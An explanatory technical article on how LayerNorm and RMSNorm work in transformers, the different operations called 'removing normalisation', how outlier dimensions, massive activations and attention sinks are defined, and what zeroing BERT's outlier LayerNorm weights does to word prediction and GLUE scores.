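# Outlier dimensions, massive activations and why transformers fail when normalisation is removed

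## What normalisation layers do and what it means to remove them

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Normalisation layers between a transformer's main computing steps rescale the numbers passing through the network so that their typical size stays the same. Designers include these layers to keep training stable, but the layers also run whenever someone uses the trained model. Trained transformers also have a few coordinates with values far larger than all the others, and the normalisation layers rescale those along with everything else.

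This arrangement breaks easily. Zeroing a few dozen normalisation weights can ruin BERT, a text-analysis model that Google released in 2018, and removing the rescaling from a trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, makes it fail immediately. Two claims often accompany these results. The first is that the oversized coordinates cause the failure. The second is that layers fail because their inputs are at the wrong scale, even though the information the model needs is still present. Either claim could be true without the other. Testing them requires knowing exactly what a normalisation layer computes and which operation each experiment used, because at least five different operations are called "removal".

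### The parts of a transformer

The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer by a vector of $d$ numbers (768 in BERT-base), called the token's hidden state. Two kinds of block update it. An attention block brings in information from other tokens by computing a weight for each one and taking the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. A feed-forward block processes each token separately, passing its vector through a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and another matrix. Each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

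### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation that BERT and GPT-2 use. For a hidden state $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's coordinates, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Training sets a scaling factor $\gamma$ and a bias $\beta$ for each dimension, and all tokens share them. The layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each token, both in training and in use.

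RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2+\varepsilon}.$$

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's benefit comes from rescaling and that centring is unnecessary. The paper's models scored about as well with RMSNorm as with LayerNorm and ran 7 to 64 percent faster. Meta's Llama language models use RMSNorm.

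Both operations ignore the overall size of their input. Multiply $x$ by a positive constant $\alpha$, and the mean and the spread grow by the same factor, which then cancels. With $v$ for the variance and $\varepsilon$ written out,

$$\frac{\alpha(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 v+\varepsilon}}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon/\alpha^2}}.$$

The scale factor $\alpha$ affects the output only through the $\varepsilon$ term. If $v=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, making the input ten times larger changes the output by about five parts in a million. So, apart from the centring, a normalisation layer keeps the direction of a hidden state and discards its length.

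Normalisation also limits the size of each coordinate. The squares of the normalised coordinates average to one, so before scaling by $\gamma$ none of them can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 27.7 for $d=768$. For example, if a hidden state has 767 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000, its root mean square is about 36, and RMSNorm reduces the large coordinate to 27.7 and the others to 0.028. If the large coordinate were 10,000 instead, it would still come out at 27.7, but the others would fall to 0.0028. The next layer therefore never receives an extreme value at full size, but that value still sets the scale of every other coordinate of its token.

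### Post-LN and pre-LN

Transformers differ in where they normalise. With $F$ for an attention or feed-forward block and Norm for either operation, the two designs are

$$\text{post-LN:}\quad x_{l+1}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(x_l+F_l(x_l)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{pre-LN:}\quad x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big).$$

The original transformer and BERT are post-LN, while GPT-2 and Llama are pre-LN. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that an untrained post-LN model has large gradients near its output, so training has to begin with very small steps. Without this warm-up, the paper's German-to-English post-LN model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a translation score out of 100, compared with about 34 with warm-up. Pre-LN models trained well without warm-up.

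Blocks receive normalised inputs in both designs, but the normalisation happens in different places. In a post-LN model, the output of each normalisation layer feeds both the next block and the residual path. Each coordinate of that output equals $\gamma_i\hat{x}_i+\beta_i$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalised value, whose magnitude cannot exceed $\sqrt{d}$. Size therefore cannot accumulate from layer to layer, and a coordinate that stays extreme throughout the model must get its extreme value from this expression again at every normalisation layer. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are therefore an obvious place to look for outliers in BERT.

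In a pre-LN model only the copy that enters the block passes through normalisation. The stream runs past it unchanged, and after $L$ blocks it is a plain sum:

$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big).$$

If one block adds a huge value to a coordinate of this sum, the value stays there until a later block adds its negative. The blocks in between receive a normalised copy of the sum, in which division has reduced the value to at most $\sqrt{d}$, times $\gamma$. The sum tends to have a high variance by the end, so pre-LN models normalise it once more before the prediction, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) explains.

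The final normalisation layer also removes a reason for training to keep the residual stream small. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that, with $\varepsilon=0$, the gradient of the loss at the last hidden state $h$ has no component along $h$, so making $h$ longer or shorter does not change the loss. This result covers only the overall length of $h$. A single huge coordinate also changes the direction of $h$, so the proof does not explain why the large values gather at so few coordinates.

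### What folds into the neighbouring weights

Much of a normalisation layer is ordinary linear algebra that other weights can take over. In a pre-LN model the normalised vector goes straight into a matrix $W$ with bias $b$. Writing hidden states as rows,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W+b=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\big[\mathrm{Diag}(\gamma)W\big]+\big[\beta W+b\big],$$

so a new matrix and a new bias, in the square brackets, absorb $\gamma$ and $\beta$ exactly. Centring can move in the other direction, into the weights before the layer. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $M=I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, spells out the procedure: apply $M$ to the embeddings and to the output matrix and bias of every block, and the residual stream has mean zero everywhere.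 LayerNorm then does nothing that RMSNorm would not do.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, moved the centring out of every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT and several other models. The outputs stayed identical and the models ran 2 to 12 percent faster. Their analysis doesn't cover $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which are harder to remove from BERT because the output of a post-LN layer feeds the next block and also continues along the residual path. Changing the next block's matrix accounts only for the first of these uses.

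The division by $\sigma$ cannot be folded into a fixed matrix in either design, because doubling a normalisation layer's input leaves its output unchanged, while a matrix's output would double. Batch normalisation, an older method, can be folded because at inference it divides by statistics stored from training, which are the same for every input. Guo and colleagues note that engineers routinely do this.

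Folding also affects where an experimenter will find outliers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that TransformerLens, a software library for studying how language models work internally, folds LayerNorm weights and centres the block outputs by default when it loads a model. An unusually large $\gamma_i$ then becomes an unusually large row $i$ in the next matrix, rather than a separate number, and the model still computes the same function.

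### Five operations that go by the name of removal

Once centring, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are accounted for, only the division by each token's own scale requires a normalisation layer. Removing normalisation strictly means removing that division. The operations in the literature differ in whether they remove it and in what else they change.

| Operation | Division by the token's own scale | $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | Rest of the weights |
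|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at a few dimensions | intact | zero at those dimensions, intact elsewhere | intact |
| Deleting the layer | gone | gone, unless folded first | intact |
| Freezing the scale | one constant for all tokens | intact | intact |
| Gradual removal during fine-tuning | gone by the end | retrained | retrained |
| Training without normalisation | never there | design-dependent | learned without it |

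*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) zeroes a dimension $i$ in BERT-style models by setting $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to zero in the LayerNorm that ends each layer. In BERT-base that changes 24 numbers, two in each of 12 layers. Coordinate $i$ of the output becomes $0\cdot\hat{x}_i+0=0$ for every token, but LayerNorm still computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from all 768 inputs, including coordinate $i$, and still divides by $\sigma$. After the first modified LayerNorm, the next block therefore receives the original vector with one coordinate set to zero and the other 767 unchanged. In later layers $\sigma$ changes, because the sums it is computed from lack the zeroed value, but each LayerNorm still divides by its own $\sigma$.

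This intervention is a zero ablation of one coordinate of the hidden state, done through the normalisation weights. The model still normalises its activations, so the resulting damage is not evidence of how a model behaves without normalisation. In GPT-2, whose layers end in a feed-forward block, Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect by disabling weights in that block's output matrix, without changing LayerNorm.

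Deleting the layer passes the hidden state to the block unnormalised. The block from the earlier example would receive a coordinate of 1,000 where in training it had always received 27.7 times $\gamma_i$. In a post-LN model, deletion also lets the residual stream accumulate without being renormalised. If the experimenter has already folded $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the centring, deletion removes only the division, which amounts to fixing $\sigma$ at 1. Otherwise it removes all four at once, and a bad result could have several causes.

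Freezing the scale is more selective. It keeps the formula and swaps each token's $\sigma$ for a constant $\bar\sigma$, usually an average over many tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, call the result FakeLN:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{FakeLN}(x)-\beta=\frac{\sigma}{\bar\sigma}\,\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)-\beta\big).$$

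The equation on the right follows from the definitions. It shows that, apart from the bias, a frozen layer given the original hidden state returns a vector with exactly the right direction but a length that is off by the factor $\sigma/\bar\sigma$. This factor is close to one for a typical token. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) points out that the standard deviation in GPT-2 varies little between tokens, except at the first token and the end-of-text marker, where it is much larger. Freezing every layer at once still breaks GPT-2, because the next block's nonlinear functions turn errors of length at one layer into errors of direction.

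Interpretability researchers use a similar-looking shortcut. They run the model normally, record each token's own $\sigma$, and hold it at that value while they trace what a single component contributes. This doesn't change the model's output on that run, so it can't break the model. It can mismeasure the component's effect, though, because every component helps to set the scale that all the others share. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the shortcut with the true direct effect of each attention head, which they got by subtracting the head's output and letting the final LayerNorm recompute $\sigma$. The two differed by 49 percent of the average effect size.

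Gradual removal lets the model adjust. Heimersheim freezes one layer, or part of one, trains briefly, and moves on to the next. Kanavalau and colleagues instead blend the two forms in all the chosen layers together. In the RMSNorm version, with $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ for the token's own scale,

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(h;g)=g\,\frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma,$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant, $\tilde\gamma$ is a second set of scaling factors that training continues to adjust, and the gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0. At $g=0$ the per-token division has gone and the remainder folds into the next matrix. Their default version keeps the final normalisation layer in place, so even here "removed" needs a qualifier. The finished model has different weights from the one it started as. Its good performance shows that a working model without the division lies within reach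 of some further training, which is compatible with the original weights being useless without it.

Other researchers train models without normalisation from the start. Kanavalau and colleagues list methods such as Fixup, which relies on carefully scaled starting weights, and ReZero, which multiplies each block's output by a learned number that starts at zero. Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalisation layer with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each coordinate separately. It caps large values as normalisation does, but one coordinate can no longer shrink the rest. The only language models Heimersheim could cite that were trained with no normalisation at all were tiny, such as a four-layer model from 2024, and Baroni and colleagues doubt that the approach extends to large ones. This work concerns what training requires, and it cannot show what happens when the division by $\sigma$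 is removed from a model whose weights have adapted to it.

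## Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks told apart

Testing whether oversized coordinates make transformers fail when normalisation is removed requires a rule for deciding which coordinates are oversized. Researchers have proposed several rules, and they select different things. Some use the learned weights, others use the model's activations on text, and the rule for attention sinks uses only where attention goes. A result about one of these may therefore not hold for the others.

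### Early work on similarity measures

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, started from a problem with cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two hidden states are. In the last layer of GPT-2 it rated almost any two words as nearly identical. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia to see which coordinates produced the similarity. In all four transformers they tested, one to three of the 768 coordinates supplied most of it in the layers where the effect was strongest. A single coordinate supplied 88 percent in BERT's layer 11 and more than 99 percent in the same layer of XLNet, another text model of that period. They named these coordinates rogue dimensions.

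A coordinate can dominate the similarity measure in two ways. If it is large and nearly constant, it pushes every similarity towards one but leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged. If it varies a lot between tokens, it determines which pairs look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second effect by comparing similarities before and after deleting the top coordinate. In BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones.

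A coordinate's size was a poor guide to its importance. Zeroing the dominant coordinates in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel put all coordinates on the same scale, the similarities also moved closer to human judgements of word meaning in almost every layer. The other coordinates still contained information about meaning, but the similarity measure had obscured it. They also noticed that the rogue values depended heavily on whether the token was a full stop and whether it came first in the input. Later work on massive activations is largely about this dependence.

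*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying extremely large activations in particular dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues should probably share the credit, since they had posted their BERT results four months earlier and Timkey and van Schijndel cite them.

### Outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues define an outlier dimension by its weights. They take the LayerNorm that ends each layer and compute the mean and standard deviation of its 768 scaling factors, and likewise of its 768 biases. Dimension $i$ stands out in that layer if

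$$|\gamma_i-\bar\gamma|\ge 3s_\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad|\beta_i-\bar\beta|\ge 3s_\beta,$$

where the bars are the means and $s$ the standard deviations. It counts as an outlier dimension if this happens in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381 (counting from zero). The cut-offs aren't universal: Kovaleva and colleagues accepted a third of the layers for BERT-large and two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained BERT. The positions aren't universal either. Copies of BERT-base from Google and from the model-sharing site Hugging Face have their outliers at different coordinates.

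The rule selects unusual weights, which need not be large. At dimension 381, $\gamma$ is below average in all 12 layers and is the smallest of the 768 values in six of them. The usual description of these outliers as high-magnitude weights is therefore only partly right.

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studied outliers because they cause errors when a model's numbers are stored in 8 bits. Eight bits leave about 255 levels, and the largest value sets the spacing between them, so one huge value can cause many of the others to be rounded to zero. The paper defines outliers by activations, not normalisation weights. A dimension is an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25 percent of layers and at at least 6 percent of token positions.

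Dettmers and colleagues chose these cut-offs for practical reasons. Their 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once they kept 16-bit precision for every dimension containing a value of 6 or more. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier. In larger models the pattern hardly depends on the cut-offs. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65 to 100 percent and the share of affected token positions from 35 to 75 percent. A 13-billion-parameter model produced up to 150,000 outlier values on a 2,048-token text, all in at most seven dimensions.

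### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied individual activation values instead of whole dimensions. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. The fifth largest, 157, is borderline because it is about 800 times the median. Sun and colleagues call their definition loose and describe this model as having at most four massive activations.

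The values always appear at the same few coordinates (1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B), but only at certain tokens. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they extend to other delimiters and to words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations are a different phenomenon from the outliers in *LLM.int8()*. A massive activation is a single number, at one token and one coordinate, whereas an outlier dimension is a column of numbers with an entry for every token. Sun and colleagues applied the *LLM.int8()* criterion for outliers to two Llama models, also requiring that it hold on more than 90 of 100 texts, and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions contained massive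 activations.

That check was necessary because the definitions allow overlap. On a 4,096-token text, 6 percent is about 246 tokens, so huge values at one or two tokens aren't enough to make a dimension an outlier. The same dimension could still have exceeded 6 at hundreds of ordinary tokens, but in these two models it didn't. Sun and colleagues draw the conceptual contrast a little too sharply. They say that most values in an outlier dimension should be large, but the criterion they borrowed requires large values at only 6 percent of tokens.

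The two groups also define their quantities at different places in the network, so a cut-off of 6 or 100 means little unless one says where it applies. Sun and colleagues measured the residual stream, where values accumulate without limit. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention block's matrices and to the first matrix of the feed-forward block, and in a pre-LN model most of those inputs come straight from a normalisation layer. LLaMA2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, and its first token has massive activations of 1,264 and 781. RMSNorm reduces these to about 61 and 38 before it applies $\gamma$, so neither would pass the threshold of 100 after the layer.

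### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink". In 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the bottom two. A sink is defined by this pattern in the attention weights, regardless of the size of any coordinate.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the pattern into a number. An attention block contains many heads, each with its own attention weights. Let $A_{i,1}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to the first token in one head. For a text of $T$ tokens, the first token's average share is

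$$\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1},$$

and the head has a sink if $\alpha_1>0.3$. The model's sink rate is the proportion of its heads that pass. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it would give the first token an average of about 7 percent when $T=64$, the length Gu and colleagues used. On ordinary text the sink rate was 77 percent in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, 92 percent in LLaMA2-7B and 99 percent in LLaMA3-8B.

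Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They picked 0.3 because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the same value to Mamba, a non-transformer design from which one can still calculate an equivalent of attention weights. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average share and sets no threshold.

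The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) adds the condition that a token drawing heavy attention is a sink only if it carries little information. It also describes a rule that the total attention a token receives must exceed the average token's by a large factor, such as 1,000. If the total is a plain sum over one head's attention weights, the average is one, because the weights each token assigns sum to one. With a factor of 1,000, no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens could then qualify. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a sink would need an average share of 24 percent of the attention, which is not far from Gu's threshold.

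Looking only at the first token to find an attention sink is a shortcut that suits models that generate text from left to right. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer-based image generator, the first position was the most-attended one less than 0.1 percent of the time.

| Term | What it belongs to | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
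| Outlier dimension, by weights | the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of one coordinate | both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half the layers | 308 and 381 in BERT-base |
| Outlier dimension, by activations | one coordinate across many tokens | magnitude of at least 6.0 in 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens | up to seven dimensions in a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Massive activation | one coordinate at one token | magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median | dimension 1415 at the first token in LLaMA2-7B |
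| Attention sink | the attention that one token receives in a head | average share above 30% | the first token, in 92% of LLaMA2-7B's heads |

### Hard cases

**A large $\gamma$ with ordinary activations.** A large $\gamma$ has little effect if the normalised value it multiplies stays near zero. In BERT-base, dimensions 92, 145 and 225 pass Kovaleva and colleagues' test for $\gamma$ but fail it for $\beta$, so their rule excludes them. The definition based on activations ignores $\gamma$. This is an advantage in pre-LN models, where any rule that inspects $\gamma$ can miss a large value after folding.

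XLNet's dimension 667 is best described as an outlier dimension with unusually large values. It averages 180 in the final layer, while the other coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A few extreme tokens could not explain this, because the dimension also supplies 97 percent of the similarity between random pairs of tokens. Its average exceeds the threshold of 100 that Sun and colleagues set for massive activations, but they also require a value around 1,000 times the median magnitude. If the other values roughly follow a normal distribution, their median magnitude is about 0.5, and 180 is only about 350 times that. The dimension is also large for nearly all tokens, whereas Sun and colleagues treat rarity as a main property of massive activations.

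**The first token can be a sink without having a large norm.** Sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens in Llama-style models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found an exception when they trained several 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation. The standard pre-LN model had a sink rate of 46 percent and a largest activation of 3,818. One variant normalised the output of each block and, on the input side, only the vectors that determine attention weights. Its sink rate was 42 percent, but its largest activation was 92, too small to count as massive. It predicted text about as well as the standard model.

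Massive activations can also occur without an attention sink. When Gu and colleagues fed models one token repeated 64 times, the sink rate fell to zero in Mistral-7B and both Llama models. These models encode position only through the distances between tokens, so identical tokens get identical hidden states. All 64 tokens had massive activations, and no single one could receive more attention than the rest. GPT2-XL, which adds a learned vector for each position, kept a sink rate of 62 percent. When every token has massive activations in the same coordinate, that coordinate looks like an outlier dimension. Requiring the outlier criterion to hold on more than 90 of 100 texts prevents one unusual input from causing this misclassification.

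According to Kovaleva and colleagues' per-layer statistics, dimension 308 passes both parts of their test in eight of BERT-base's 12 layers. Its $\gamma$ is below average in layers 1 to 7 and in layer 12, but well above average in layers 8 to 11. In layer 1, $\gamma$ is less than half the average, and the dimension stands out mainly through its bias of −1.3, about 13 standard deviations from the mean.

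Dimension 308 cannot have a massive activation in any layer's output. A normalised value cannot exceed 27.7, so even with the largest $\gamma$ for this dimension (1.67, in layer 11) and that layer's bias, the output cannot exceed about 47. In a brief check on Wikipedia text, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier dimensions in up to 95 percent of tokens. Dimension 308 probably also meets the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, but this is unconfirmed because Kovaleva and colleagues don't report how many of those values reach 6.0. Zeroing dimension 308 therefore makes a limited change to almost every token's hidden state, while zeroing a massive activation in LLaMA2-13B directly changes only the first token's hidden state, but by an enormous amount.

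## Zeroing a few LayerNorm weights in BERT-style models

Early work on compressing BERT suggested that many of its weights could be removed without much harm. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, put the share at 30 to 40 percent. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing 48 of BERT-base's 110 million weights severely damages the model. These weights are the scaling factors and biases at dimensions 308 and 381 in the LayerNorm at the end of each of the 12 layers.

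### Damage to word prediction

BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens in text. Kovaleva and colleagues repeated this task on Wikipedia text with 15 percent of the tokens hidden. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Intact BERT-base had a loss of 2.30, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 10 percent every time. Zeroing the 48 weights raised the loss to 4.53, equivalent to a probability of about 1 percent. Zeroing two random dimensions gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 draws.

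Zeroing both dimensions together raised the loss by 2.23, about twice the sum of their separate increases (1.16). Zeroing 308 alone raised the loss to 3.32, and zeroing 381 alone raised it to 2.44.

The other members of the BERT family reacted in the same way:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Weights zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random dimensions zeroed | Loss, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
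| BERT-small | 2 | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Zeroing the outliers damaged RoBERTa most. Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words hidden, the intact model predicted four of them exactly and gave plausible substitutes for the other two. With its outliers zeroed, it predicted "dinner" where the text had "action" and also garbled words that weren't hidden. Zeroing only 24 parameters (one dimension) raised RoBERTa's loss to 5.23, or 2.6 times the baseline, according to the table in Kovaleva and colleagues' paper. Their text mistakenly describes this increase as almost fourfold, which is the result for zeroing 48 parameters.

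For models outside the BERT family, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed each dimension in turn, then zeroed together the ones whose removal did the most damage. Zeroing just two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA's generator and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In BART, which they tested on summarising news articles, the loss rose from 3.1 to 4.4. Because they chose the dimensions by this damage, the results show that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest, but not that unusual $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values would have identified them.

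In GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the feed-forward weights and biases that write to one coordinate in every layer. This changed about 185,000 weights, or 0.024 percent of the model, and raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Zeroing six dimensions at once raised the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, more than 300-fold. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the mild effect of zeroing a single dimension to GPT-2's size, but in their BERT results the damage grew with size, from BERT-small to BERT-large. The difference in method may be a better explanation, because GPT-2's embeddings and attention blocks could still write to the chosen coordinate, so it did not have to become zero.

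### Zeroing before and after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested BERT-base on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. They fine-tuned the model for each task, training it further on labelled examples, and then zeroed the outliers. In a second experiment they zeroed the outliers before fine-tuning. The table shows the changes in score, in points, where 100 is a perfect score. The last column comes from a replication by Puccetti and colleagues.

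| Task | Full model | 308 zeroed after | 381 zeroed after | Both zeroed after | Both zeroed before | Both zeroed after (Puccetti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 | −53.3 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 | −41.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 | −26.1 |
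| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 | −16.8 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 | −16.5 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 | −16.9 |
| RTE (implication, small dataset) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 | −11.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 | −29.2 |

Zeroing a random pair of dimensions after fine-tuning changed no score by more than 1.1 points on average. The drop on RTE looks small only because the score had little room to fall, since 51.7 percent is close to guessing on a two-way task. On MRPC, zeroing dimension 308 alone lowered the score more than zeroing both outliers, although Kovaleva and colleagues write that zeroing both is worse than zeroing one "across the board".

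Puccetti and colleagues averaged five fine-tuning runs per task and confirmed the overall pattern, but some scores varied widely between runs. With both outliers set to zero, the standard deviation was 15 points on STS-B and 16 on MRPC, so the often-quoted 44.1 is one result from a wide range. The replication isn't fully independent, because Anna Rogers co-wrote both papers. In RoBERTa, Puccetti and colleagues saw STS-B fall from 89.1 to 5.4 and MNLI from 87.6 to 44.9, mostly because of dimension 588.

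Zeroing 308 harms word prediction more than zeroing 381 does, but the reverse is true on most GLUE tasks. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model less dependent on 308 before they zeroed it. When they zeroed one layer at a time, losing 308 hurt word prediction most in the last layers, which are the ones fine-tuning changes most.

When the weights were zeroed before fine-tuning, BERT recovered almost completely. Kovaleva and colleagues report an average remaining loss of 1.1 points, but the nine scores in their table (MNLI has two test sets) give an average of about 1.5. They also report an average loss of 0.31 points for random dimensions, but the average change in their table is almost exactly zero. Averaging the sizes of the changes and ignoring their signs gives 0.31. Neither slip alters the conclusion, and differences this small mean little in single runs,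 where zeroing dimension 308 before fine-tuning lowered the RTE score by 5.1 points and zeroing 381 raised it by 4.0. Still, all nine scores fell when both were zeroed, so zeroing both may slightly reduce performance.

Kovaleva and colleagues expected the model to recover with fine-tuning, because even a BERT with random weights can learn GLUE tasks fairly well that way. For the same reason, the recovery alone doesn't prove that the damaged model had kept its information. They also don't say whether they held the 48 weights at zero during fine-tuning or let training change them. This could matter, because *LayerNorm* (2024), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, found that LayerNorm's weights change more than BERT's other components during fine-tuning on GLUE. The same paper cites Kovaleva and colleagues as showing that "disabling LayerNorm" is disastrous for BERT. That overstates their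 result, since they changed only 48 of the 18,432 weights in the output LayerNorms and left the normalisation in place.

### Magnitude, location and timing

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether these weights are important because they are large or because they sit at the same coordinate in every layer. In BERT-base, they zeroed the 12 largest scaling factors, wherever they were, along with the biases at the same places, and the loss rose to 2.72. The loss was 3.21 when they instead zeroed the 12 largest biases and their scaling factors, and 3.32 when they zeroed dimension 308, which also accounts for 12 pairs of weights. With 24 pairs, the loss was 2.74 for the largest scaling factors, 3.42 for the largest biases and 4.53 for the two outlier dimensions. They conclude that a consistent position matters as well as magnitude.

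The test on the largest biases probably zeroed several of the outliers' own weights, because dimension 308 has the largest bias in six of the 12 layers and 381 has the largest in two more. This overlap would explain why the result came so close to the one for 308. The result for the largest scaling factors differs much more clearly from the one for 308, though that test probably zeroed some of 308's weights too.

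Kovaleva and colleagues also varied which layers they altered. Zeroing both dimensions in only the first layer or only the last had almost no effect. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and extending the zeroing to earlier layers did more damage. Post-LN layers regenerate extreme values from their own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so a coordinate zeroed in one layer can reappear in a later one. This probably explains why zeroing only the first layer has little effect and why the same position has to be zeroed throughout. Since zeroing only the last layer is nearly harmless, the results suggest that the final word predictions hardly use these coordinates directly. The damage arises in the later blocks, which do use them.

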